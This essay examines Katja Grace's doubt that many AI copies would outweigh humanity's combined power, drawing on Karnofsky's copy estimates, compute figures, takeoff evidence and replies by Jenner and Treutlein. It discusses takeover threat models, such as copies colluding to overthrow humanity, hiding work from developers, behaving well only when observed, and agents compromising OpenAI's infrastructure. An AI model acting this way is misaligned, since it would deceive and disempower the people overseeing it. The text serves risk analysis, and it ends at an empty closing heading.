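# Katja Grace's doubt that many AI copies would outweigh humanity's combined power

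## The claim Grace questioned and what her doubt amounts to

Existential risk (x-risk) from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. A common argument for worrying about it is roughly that AI systems will become more capable than humans and have goals of their own, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AI systems will win. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace went through this argument step by step and listed the places where she found something missing. Her largest group of objections concerns the last step. She questions whether AI systems that outperform any single person would also be more powerful than humanity, with its stock of knowledge, its institutions and its machines.

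Many people argue that once a company has an AI system, it can run a great many copies of it, and that together they would surely outweigh humanity. Grace objected that this argument leaves open how much AI thinking there would be and whose purposes it would serve. She never argued that a great many copies would be weak.

### The essay and its standing

Grace is the lead researcher of AI Impacts, which by its own account she and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano started in 2014. The project is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and tries to answer large questions about the future of AI, such as how abruptly it will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It breaks each question into smaller ones until it reaches something a researcher can look up. In 2021 Grace told Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that this had led her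 to ask whether decent cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's, and she remarked that people who discuss abstract things tend not to check them against evidence. She repeats this complaint throughout the 2022 essay by asking "how much?" about claims that give a direction but no size.

She dated the essay 31 August 2022. AI Impacts (2022) filed it under October, with the subtitle "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk", and it appeared on 14 October on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The sixteen objections fall into four sections. Section A has two about whether AI systems will have goals in the dangerous sense, section B has four about whether those goals will be bad, and section C has nine about whether the systems could overpower humanity. Section D has a single objection to the whole argument. Nearly every item ends with a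 sketch of what the world might look like if the objection mattered, which readers can compare with events.

Grace claims less for this list than some of her readers have. She calls the items "gaps" and warns that a gap may be fillable, that someone may already have filled it in work she had not read, and that she might even expect it to be filled. She had built her version of the argument from conversations and "various reading", and she posted her objections so that others could respond before she wrote reference pages. She guessed that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

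The probabilities Grace gave soon afterwards fit that reading, since they show that she did not dismiss the danger. Around the turn of 2023, she told van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write the newsletter *Future Matters*, that she put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 7%. She had reached that figure by putting numbers on the parts of the argument and combining them. A few months later, in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds*, she put the chance of the world's destruction at about 19% and said that her estimate might since have risen. She also said that none of her counterarguments was decisive.

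### The basic case

The "basic case" is Grace's name for the argument she set out to test. It has three steps.

Step I is the claim that if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. A system that can work out how to reach an objective is worth more to a buyer than one that needs a person to plan every stage. Training may also produce goals that nobody intended. And according to "coherence arguments", a system with somewhat inconsistent goals is under pressure to become more consistent, and so to pursue its goals more strongly.

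According to step II, the outcomes such systems pursue will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write down human goals or how to reliably give a powerful system a chosen goal. Harmful goals are easy to find and can be useful for a while. Grace's example is an AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue, which might profit the company for some time before it had enough influence to harm society openly.

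Step III adds that if most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. It goes beyond step II by claiming that a set of such systems, "of a scale likely to occur", could take control of the future from humans. Section C is about this claim. The phrase about scale matters a good deal because the basic case gives no figure for it.

Grace describes two ways step III could come true, one of which is rapid destruction. A superhuman AI might design devastating technology or out-scheme everyone, either because it is already brilliant enough or because it improves itself in a fast cycle, an "intelligence explosion". It might not need to be that brilliant if minds only mildly better than ours could find highly destructive ideas.

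The other route is gradual. AI systems, being more intelligent, would on average acquire more power and resources than humans do, until they controlled the future. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, explains that the means could be as ordinary as salaries, investment income, alliances, persuasion and political action. On this account, killing everyone is an extreme case of using competence to get one's way.

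Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) have since developed the gradual route further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose their influence without any coordinated grab for power by AI. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, they say, and that need fades as machines become more competitive than people in nearly every role. Unlike Grace's version of the gradual route, their argument does not depend on superior intelligence winning a contest, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

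### What "superhuman", "copy" and "agent" mean

In a footnote, Grace defines superhuman AI systems as ones "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Section C depends on this definition. If "superhuman" meant unlimited ability, such a mind could overpower humanity more or less by stipulation. Under her definition, step III has to infer from AI systems being better than the best person that they would be stronger than all people together with everything they have built, and she asks what justifies that inference.

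Describing what a vastly superior mind could do is therefore not enough to answer Grace. The reply also needs a reason to think that somewhat superhuman systems would quickly become vastly superior, or that their numbers would make up the difference. When Grace and two co-authors rewrote the basic case in 2024 for AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, they kept roughly the same threshold, a system that does almost every task at least as well as any human and some tasks much better.

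A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Loading the file onto suitable hardware creates one running instance, or copy, which can work on one task while other copies work on others. Training another surgeon takes many years, whereas running another copy of a trained model takes only more hardware. Each copy also starts with the same abilities as the original and, presumably, any leanings the original acquired in training.

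Section C never speaks of copies, though. Grace writes of "a set of AI systems" and of the total "cognitive labor" they represent, meaning useful thinking treated as a quantity, in the way an economist might treat hours of work. The two ways of counting can come apart. A million copies of a feeble system may do less useful thinking than a thousand copies of a strong one, and a million idle copies do none. Her measure is the more general of the two, and an argument from copies has to pass through it: so many copies, each doing so much useful work. (Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, had made an estimate of the number of copies earlier in 2022.)

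The kind of system doing the thinking also matters. An agent pursues goals by choosing its own actions, while a tool AI does cognitive work when a person directs it but has no aims of its own. Grace (2026), in *AI*, explains the difference by calling agents "guys". In her account, human thinking always comes attached to a guy, somebody with interests who acts to advance them, whereas tools can in effect think but probably have no agenda. The same post comes close to the idea of copies, which is missing from section C. She writes that people will be able to create new AI agents trivially, and she expects their number to explode.

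### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of Grace's position often slide between three claims:

- One AI system, smarter than any person, could overpower humanity.
- A very large number of AI systems could overpower humanity.
- AI systems will in fact be that numerous, that united and that free to act.

She doubts that one superhuman AI system, or "a small number" of them, could take over the world, and her doubt is about rapid takeover in particular. She writes that AI systems "probably can't take over the world" if they are in total only slightly more capable than the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Her main reason is that human power comes more from societies than from individual minds. She illustrates this with a genius stuck in the Stone Age and the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project.

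Grace grants that a very large number of AI copies could outweigh humanity's combined power. She says AI systems that were together as capable as a million 21st-century human civilisations probably could take over the world, at least in this century. She also says that if people kept building hardware, AI would presumably do most of the world's cognitive labour at some point.

Her two examples are very far apart. One is a single von Neumann, and the other is a million civilisations, or about eight quadrillion people if each civilisation has eight billion. Headcount is a crude measure of capability, and Grace herself writes only "as capable (in some sense)". Still, the threshold for takeover could lie almost anywhere between the two, and she does not try to place it, so she does not claim that it is high.

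The last claim calls for a forecast, which she says the basic case has not supplied. She titles the relevant part "Quantity of new cognitive labor is an empirical question, not addressed". Besides the total amount of thinking, one would need to know how much of it is goal-directed and highly intelligent, how much of that serves the AI systems' own goals instead of the tasks people set them, and how much of that goes into taking over the world. Each restriction reduces the relevant quantity by an unknown amount. In conversation with Hear This Idea, she called it "pretty unspecified" how much intelligence goes toward what, and pointed out that even misaligned systems (ones whose goals differ from those their makers intended) might have to spend most of their effort on what humans want so that humans keep running them.

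Grace's best guess is that AI systems coordinate better than humans do. But systems that coordinate well may still have different aims, and she also imagines worlds in which many AI systems strive for different things. A common aim is somewhat more plausible among copies of a single model, because they share an origin. Grace does not consider this in Section C, which is a fair criticism of her argument.

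Grace thinks freedom to act depends heavily on affordances, meaning what society lets someone do, such as own property, hold a job, sign contracts or vote. Humans might withhold many of these from AIs.

The claims are separate, so evidence about one may not change Grace's mind about another. An estimate that an enormous number of copies could run at once would help establish how many systems there would be, but not whose goals they would serve. Similarly, a proof that no lone genius could have matched the Manhattan Project would not weaken the argument that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers.

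Grace has been explicit that finding the argument for danger insufficient does not show that AI is safe. Section D of the essay applies the basic case for AI danger to corporations, which also have goals and outdo any individual but have not destroyed the world. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that this was a compelling reason to think the case as stated insufficient, but not to think that bad things won't happen. She thought almost every part of the case needed to be more quantitative. The 2024 rewrite for AI Impacts lists this first among its open questions, describing whether the argument succeeds as "a quantitative question, not an analytical one".

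### The parts of section C

Seven of the nine parts bear directly on how much power many AI systems would have. "Human success isn't from individual intelligence" is about the gap between a clever mind and a productive society. "Headroom" is Grace's word for how much better than humans it is possible to be at a task. In "Intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage", she asks whether greater ability beats money, allies and social standing. Another part is about whether AI agents would be far better than people equipped with tool AI, and "Trust" is about whether humans would want to employ systems they cannot verify. "Quantity of new cognitive labor" and "Speed of intelligence growth is ambiguous" cover how much AI thinking there would be and how fast it would grow or improve.

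The remaining two points bear on it less directly. In "Unclear that many goals realistically incentivise taking over the universe", Grace observes that taking over the universe would help a little with almost any goal, including goals in her own romantic life, but would take far too much effort to be worth attempting. It may be easier for AI systems. Whether it would be so much easier that takeover becomes the obvious choice is, to her, another open quantitative question, and the answer affects how much of a large AI population's effort would go into takeover. In "Key concepts are vague", she notes that "control" and "power" are hard to define, and that control is not zero-sum, so one party can gain some without another losing the same amount. She guesses that further work would clear up the vagueness without harming the basic case.

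## Whether greater intelligence can match what a whole society does

Introductions to AI risk often start with the argument that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something even more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace disputes this explanation of human dominance in the first part of section C, "Human success isn't from individual intelligence", arguing that people get most of their power from belonging to a society. If so, a machine that outdoes any one person has surpassed only a small part of what makes humans powerful.

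### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Grace compares two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average person in 21st-century America who can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. Grace says intelligence probably did produce much of what Bob enjoys, but it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, accumulated as people shared their small discoveries. Bob can also coordinate with others much better, using banks and instant messaging, while the most Alice can manage might be an occasional meeting where several tribes trade. Grace names *The Secrets of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, as the standard reference for this view, and admits that she had not read it.

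If someone in Bob's society were twice as smart as anybody else, their technology would not be twice as good. They might earn more and buy a larger share of the same goods, but each person contributes so little to the society's technology that doubling one person's contribution would change almost nothing. Grace thinks people overlook this when they imagine that an entity somewhat smarter than a human would quickly have technology somewhat better than humanity's.

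Grace's main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, and von Neumann's joining did not make it a quick job. She therefore argues that expecting an entity somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". She allows that a few individuals may have kept the project from taking twice as many person-years, though she suspects they were mostly the people running it. A single superhuman AI might similarly save a lot of effort on one research problem without making human researchers obsolete across many problems.

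Alice's situation is a poor guide to an AI's, however, because an AI would not start in the Stone Age and can read the internet. Grace points out that some knowledge is not online. People also learn by copying one another's habits, and a factory's owner can use the ideas of the engineers who built it even if nobody wrote them down. But she thinks AI systems could probably acquire this knowledge too, given the same opportunities as people. Her best guess is that they "easily do better than humans" at using humanity's stock of information and at coordinating.

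Grace concedes that if human power comes from shared knowledge and coordination, and AI systems are better at using both, then AI may be just as dangerous even if the usual story about human success is wrong. She still has two doubts. First, society might not let AI systems use what they know, for instance by denying them wages or legal rights. Second, she expects greater intelligence to yield society-level accomplishments only for "a society-scale entity".

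Grace returned to the comparison with animals two years later. Grace and Young (2024) listed the main arguments for worry in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, and Grace, Young and Hart (2024) wrote up the comparison separately in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. They quote Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2015 that two species are going to have conflict if both want to be dominant. The first premise, in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, concerns the main reason that humans dominate other species. If that reason is the individual human brain, one sufficiently clever machine might be enough to dominate humans in turn. If it is culture and cooperation, AI would need those as well, and a large population of copies would fit the word "species" better than a single machine.

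### How many copies would make up the difference

One AI would struggle to make up a factor of a hundred thousand, but a hundred thousand copies would supply it. They could divide up the work and share what they learned, as people do. Grace writes that her argument "doesn't preclude" great progress by AI systems whose combined ability exceeds that of many people.

Speed matters as well as numbers. An AI no cleverer than a person but a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in a year, so one AI is not necessarily comparable to one human. If a project needs N people, and each copy is k times as productive as a person at human speed and runs s times faster, then N / (k × s) copies would match the workforce. A project of 100,000 people would take 50,000 copies if each were twice as productive as a person and ran at human speed, or 100 copies if each were as productive as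 a person at human speed but ran a thousand times faster. Holden Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies could run at once is far above either number.

The formula assumes that a project consists entirely of thinking that divides evenly among workers, but most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and operated plants. Far fewer than a hundred thousand minds could replace the project's thinkers, but any number of copies would still need people or machines to pour concrete and enrich uranium. Faster thinking also does not make a chemical reaction run faster. Good simulations can reduce this obstacle by replacing some experiments, but they do not remove it.

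Grace's argument that AI systems would share their discoveries with humans is also weaker when there are many copies. She expects moderately superhuman systems to add to the stock of knowledge they share with humans, because they have no more reason to build a competing stock than a household has to leave the economy and develop its own technology. That seems right for one AI, but a hundred thousand copies in a company's data centres are more like a large research laboratory, and laboratories do keep results to themselves. The company would be the first to benefit from that secrecy, and the copies would gain from it only if they were also hiding things from the company.

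Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, respond to the Manhattan Project example differently. They say it makes little sense to ask whether "a superhuman AI" could take over, because people will keep building more capable systems until some of them can. People want difficult things done, they argue, and competition makes those things more difficult. If one party has an AI that places election advertisements extremely well, the other party needs an AI that can beat it. This may well be true, and it means that a weak first generation would offer no lasting safety. But it replaces a claim about somewhat superhuman systems with a claim about later ones. Humanity would also be getting stronger, partly by using AI, so the level of ability needed for takeover would keep rising. Whether AI systems reach that level depends on how fast each side improves.

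### Problems that depend on the best mind

Grace acknowledges an exception to her argument in her seventh footnote, which is that adding workers does not always help. Suppose mathematics problems come in levels of difficulty, and several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10, so society as a whole can't either. The first AI to solve one is only slightly better than the best human, but by this measure it has surpassed all of society.

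The footnote is about cases where only the best contribution counts, so a society with a million people at level 9 still only reaches level 9. Building a bomb is closer to adding up everyone's work, and the total for those million people would be enormous.

When an AI solves a problem that everyone else had failed to solve, it can be hard to tell whether it reached a higher level of intelligence or simply did more work. Finding even a short proof can take an immense amount of searching, perhaps a million failed attempts, and extra copies can do that searching.

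An AI also learns its mathematics from what people have written, and a mathematician may guide its approach. When such an AI surpasses society, its achievement is partly society's own work, so its situation is more like Bob's than Alice's.

A mathematical proof does not by itself give anyone control, but the footnote matters for takeover if weapons design or political strategy also contains level 10 problems whose answers are easy to use once found. The basic case includes this possibility when it mentions highly destructive ideas that minds only mildly better than ours could find. If such ideas exist, a small number of copies might be able to do great harm. If most of the difficulty lies in building and testing, the Manhattan Project is the better model. Grace does not say which situation is more common.

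### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting competitions provide a rare direct comparison between a group of people and a group of AI systems. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots (AI programs that predict events) and compares the best of them with professional human forecasters. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. In an earlier round, ten professionals forecast 96 of the bots' 348 questions, on subjects from politics to the environment, and Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so the bots could not copy them.

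*AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the professional team had beaten the bot team in every comparison up to then. But bots were ranking higher in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete alongside people. One of Metaculus' own bots placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. The second bot was also 33rd of the 54 entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the people it beat took part only occasionally.

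Such results measure how well bots forecast, and are only weak evidence about what greater numbers would add. Neither side had to run an organisation or build anything. The bots also came from many makers, whereas the argument from copies concerns many instances of one model.

That last difference matters because combining forecasts works best when the forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose no forecaster consistently errs in one direction, each forecaster's error has variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has error variance σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance to 28% of a single forecaster's. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten reduces it only to 82%, and averaging a million reduces it to 80%. Copies of one model would probably be closer to the second case, because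 they share their training.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* provides a small piece of evidence on this. Eleven of Metaculus' own bots ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, each with a different setup for searching for information. Their scores were so close that chance could account for the differences. This suggests that the underlying model mattered more than the search tools, though similar scores do not prove that the bots made the same mistakes.

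If a million copies all answer a question in the same way, they might be hardly wiser about it than ten. They could still answer a million different questions, or try a million different approaches to one proof. How much copies add depends on whether the work needs more labour or independent judgement.

### From many copies to joint power

In section D, Grace applies much the same basic case to corporations instead of AI systems, which bears on whether large numbers translate into joint power. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that people want it to have, and by that argument a group of corporations should be able to take the future out of human hands. Corporations do cause problems, but people do not generally consider them a threat to humanity's existence.

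One obvious reply is that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them. Another is that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace accepts that such differences might save the argument about AI, but she says the argument has to mention them, because otherwise it applies equally to corporations.

Jenner and Treutlein see no clear way for a corporation to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs relatively few people, who only partly share its aims, and it loses a lot to poor coordination. They expect AI systems to be able to scale up much further. Lower coordination costs would clearly matter, since a huge corporation whose members all wanted the same thing and exchanged ideas at machine speed would be frightening. Existing corporations are not obviously harmless either, since they are building advanced AI.

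I have no objection to filling the gap with these replies, but they change what someone arguing that AI is dangerous has to show.

If corporations are safe because they are small and divided, then AI systems are dangerous only to the extent that they are numerous and united. AI Impacts still lists the corporation objection against the argument from competent AI agents, and asks for an explanation of why corporations are not an existential risk. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* did not think an explanation was necessary. But an explanation is useful even if it seems obvious, because it determines what to look for in AI systems.

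A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's response challenged them on unity with an analogy about soldiers. A small group of coordinated civilians could once defeat a trained soldier armed with a sword and shield. Guns, cannons and missiles have since made each soldier far more powerful. If growing more capable were enough to take over, a single soldier should eventually be able to conquer the world. The reader granted that the idea is not completely fanciful, since the Spanish began conquering the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. But no soldier today can seize even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too.

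Military coups are the closest example of a small group overpowering a society, and they require a good part of the army to join in. Many fail because the plotters cannot trust one another. Someone willing to break an oath to the government may also betray fellow plotters. One reader therefore thought the disagreement depended on whether AI systems would collude by default. Copies have a lot in common, but coordination is hard, especially in secret.

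Either Jenner or Treutlein replied for both, agreeing that their response had not dealt with this well. The writer considered collusion "pretty likely at some point", but gave two other reasons for worry. AI might improve so fast that it outgrew human institutions before they could adapt. Or AI systems might never openly break the rules, while people who still owned the economy on paper found it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it. The second possibility resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and does not require the systems to conspire.

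Copies differ from soldiers in ways that could make a conspiracy easier. An AI could add like-minded conspirators by buying hardware, which a general cannot do. A copy considering a plot could also expect other copies to respond much as it would, which removes some of the mistrust that ruins coups. But this similarity could also protect people. If one copy would report the plot, most of the others probably would too, and a developer who discovered the problem could retrain the model behind all of them.

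Different models would have to bargain. Two AI systems might agree to build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, which two people cannot do. To trust the deal, though, each would need to know its own goals and check that the successor had them. Large neural networks are hard to interpret, perhaps even for the AI systems themselves, so they could face the same alignment problem as human developers. One group of systems might also do better by exposing the others in exchange for a reward, if humans could make a believable offer.

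Disunity among AI systems would not guarantee human safety, however. The Spanish conquerors of the Americas fought one another during the conquest and still won. A takeover would need only enough copies to overcome the humans and other AI systems that resisted.

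## How much thinking many AI copies would add, and how soon

Grace's two examples, one von Neumann and a million human civilisations, are enormously far apart. Anyone who argues that AI systems will be dangerous because of their numbers has to estimate where real systems would fall between them. That depends on how much thinking the systems would do and how much of it would go towards gaining power.

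### From total thinking to thinking about takeover

Grace gives no formula, but the total and the shares she asks about amount to a product:

effort towards takeover = N × a × b × c

N is the total amount of AI thinking, measured in human-equivalents (one human-equivalent is the useful thinking one person does). a is the share of N that comes from capable, goal-directed systems, b is the share of a that serves the systems' own goals, and c is the share of b that goes into gaining power.

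As an illustration, suppose there are 300 million human-equivalents of AI thinking, half of it comes from capable agents, a tenth of that serves the agents' own goals, and a tenth of that goes into gaining power. Then 1.5 million human-equivalents (300 million × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) would go into gaining power. That is 0.5% of the total, but fifteen times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. If the last two shares were 1%, the figure would be 15,000, and if all three were 100%, it would be 300 million. Nobody has measured these shares, so even with a perfect estimate of the total number of human-equivalents, the number that go into gaining power would be uncertain by a factor of thousands.

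The product can also be misleading when the workers are copies. In a large group of people, a tenth might be disloyal. Copies of one model have the same dispositions, so b and c may be close to zero or close to one for all of them. A share of 0.1 is then more like a 10% chance that every copy is disloyal. In the example, there would be a 1% chance that 150 million human-equivalents were working on a takeover and a 99% chance that none were. The average is still 1.5 million, but a society that could contain that many might well lose to 150 million.

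This all-or-nothing picture is probably too simple. Several companies train models, and those models could have different dispositions. Disloyal copies might also spend nearly all their time on assigned work to avoid suspicion, which would keep c low even if every copy were waiting for an opportunity.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimated the number of copies. He argues that because training a model takes far more computation than running it, whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

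Karnofsky took his figures, with some adjustments, from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation advanced AI would need. He assumed that training would take about 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that running one copy would take about 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so that is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each.

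Karnofsky describes the result as "several hundred million copies," or 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about five billion. That percentage doesn't account for hours worked, and copies don't need to sleep. If each copy ran around the clock and was as productive per hour as a person, 300 million of them would do the work of more than a billion people working 40-hour weeks. He also expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies on the same machines.

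The AI copies in his argument need only be about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. All their extra power comes from their numbers, so it is hard to dismiss his argument by doubting the value of extra intelligence.

Karnofsky, however, in effect sets the shares a, b and c in the product to one. He asks readers to suppose that, for some reason, AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and leaves why they would do so to later posts. He relies on the same premise when he argues that a balance of power between rival AI owners would not protect people, because the rivals' AI systems would be on the same side. An appendix sketches how a large AI population might stop people from switching it off.

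Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity if they all tried. Grace could accept that and still doubt that they would be numerous and united enough in practice. But Karnofsky's estimate does weaken any suggestion that AI copies would add only a small amount of thinking in total.

### What existing hardware could run

Karnofsky's estimate was for hardware of about 2036. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, made a similar estimate for hardware that already existed in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They concluded that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

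They first estimated OpenAI's daily number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's message traffic was about 20 trillion. Their final median estimate was 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into people was the harder step. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would give only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two approaches.

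A third approach gives a much lower number. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a common guess, OpenAI's hardware could have run only about 100,000 brains. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14, it could have run about a million. Evidently nobody knows the number of human-equivalents to within a factor of ten, even for one company with known hardware.

Denain and colleagues also limit their claim to tasks that AI can already do. Seven million digital workers could not replace seven million employees, because most jobs include tasks the models fail at no matter how long they run. This limit will matter less as models improve.

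OpenAI owns only a small part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If all of these chips were as productive as OpenAI's were in the 2025 estimate, at about 15 workers per chip, they would do the work of roughly 290 million people. In a rougher estimate, *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed equates half an hour on an H100 with an hour of expert labour on tasks that models already solve. A chip running all day would then do six eight-hour days of work, and 20 million chips would do the work of 120 million people.

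These totals are close to Karnofsky's, but no one could use all those chips at once for a single purpose, because they belong to many owners and much of the hardware is busy training models. Demand also limits how many AI workers are used. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the number worldwide at only 6.8 million. One of its methods divides the roughly $90 billion that AI providers earn in a year by the price of a digital worker's output. This measures how much AI labour customers pay for, which can be far below what the machines could supply.

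Headcounts also leave out speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In thinking time alone, that equals 50 million people. But the copies might be more dangerous than 50 million people, because they could finish a year's planning in about a week.

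### How fast the amount is growing

Grace imagined how the world might look if her point about quantity mattered. In that scenario, AI thinking would start as "a minuscule fraction" of all thinking, and little of it would go into grabbing power. It would take several decades to become most of the world's thinking, and by then people would have had plenty of practice dealing with AI power grabs.

Grace's starting point of 7 million workers was reasonable. That is about 0.14% of the world's working-age population, though the estimates for all AI hardware come to between 2% and 6%. Her timescale of decades is harder to defend. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If that fall came entirely from efficiency, and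 companies used all the savings to run more copies, the same hardware could run 13 times as many workers every year, and 7 million would become five billion in less than three years. Prices can also fall for other reasons, and companies may use the savings to run better models instead. Still, the trend would have to slow enormously for the change to take decades.

In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents ran for less total time than the researchers worked until June 2026, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

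However, an hour of an agent's time is not necessarily equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, and measuring agents' work in human-equivalents averages over their uneven abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated in November that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.

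According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This fits Grace's expectation that most AI thinking would go to assigned tasks. But in July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The incident shows that some of the agents' effort went into things OpenAI did not want, but it doesn't prove that they had independent goals, because an agent can break rules to finish an assigned task.

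Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it affects both how good each copy is and how many there are. In "Speed of intelligence growth is ambiguous", Grace answers two arguments for a fast takeoff. One is that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees despite similar brains, so a small step past human level might bring an enormous gain. She replies that part of the human advantage may lie in communication, and that AI researchers might not find whatever else made the difference just as AI passes human level.

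The other argument is that AI will improve AI, and the improved AI will then improve it further. Grace points out that technology has long helped to improve technology without an explosion, so a feedback loop is alarming only if it is fast. There was little direct evidence about its speed in 2022, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides some. Staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

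METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other developers' models lowers the main estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

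A doubling of speed could lead to a modest change or an explosive one. Suppose the next step of progress takes time T, and each step makes research m times as fast, after allowing for later steps being harder. The steps then take T, T/m, T/m² and so on. If m stays above 1, any number of steps fits within a total time of T × m/(m − 1). If T is one year, that limit is two years when m is 2 and eleven years when m is 1.1. If m is 1 or less, the total time has no limit and there is no explosion.

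METR compared the current speed of progress with an earlier speed, which does not settle what m will be. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) found the alarming result that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. It is not yet known whether it will compound. Grace had imagined AI contributing to research about as much as earlier technologies did, without producing a superintelligence "in minutes". METR's findings don't suggest that it would take only minutes, but a lab whose progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of its own AI, is hard to describe as business as usual.

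### Whether a slow start would help

Jenner and Treutlein would reply that even if AI thinking starts small and grows slowly, this only postpones the danger, because people will keep building more capable systems. Grace agrees that AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else changes, but she argues that a long period with little advanced AI would probably prevent immediate disaster and give humanity a better chance of controlling a slow power grab.

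The disagreement is about what people could do with the extra time. In the discussion under Jenner and Treutlein's response, one of the two said their main doubt was how much a slow takeoff helps. Developers usually fix a product by releasing it, watching it fail and trying again. That does not work if an AI behaves well only while it is being observed, or if it improves whatever people measure while what they care about gets worse. People would then learn little from more years of apparent success. In a reply to another reader, one of the two also predicted that AI would improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it.

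A reader in that discussion doubted that takeoff would take less than about six months, but worried that society might fail to adapt even with years of clear warning. Delay isn't enough by itself, but it is valuable if people use it to learn how to check an AI's goals, or to pass laws that would be impossible to write in a hurry.

Delay can also help without ever leading to perfect safety. Another reader noted that the total risk can stay well below certainty if the risk in each period falls quickly enough. A constant 5% risk of catastrophe every year adds up to about 92% over fifty years, but if the risk starts at 5% and halves every year, the total never reaches 10%. Jenner and Treutlein accepted that their response had not dealt with this point well.

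Slowing down one kind of AI may not slow the growth of AI as a whole. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A slow start would need limits on all the hardware, since limits on one kind of model would mostly change which models people run.

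### Grace's later view of quantity

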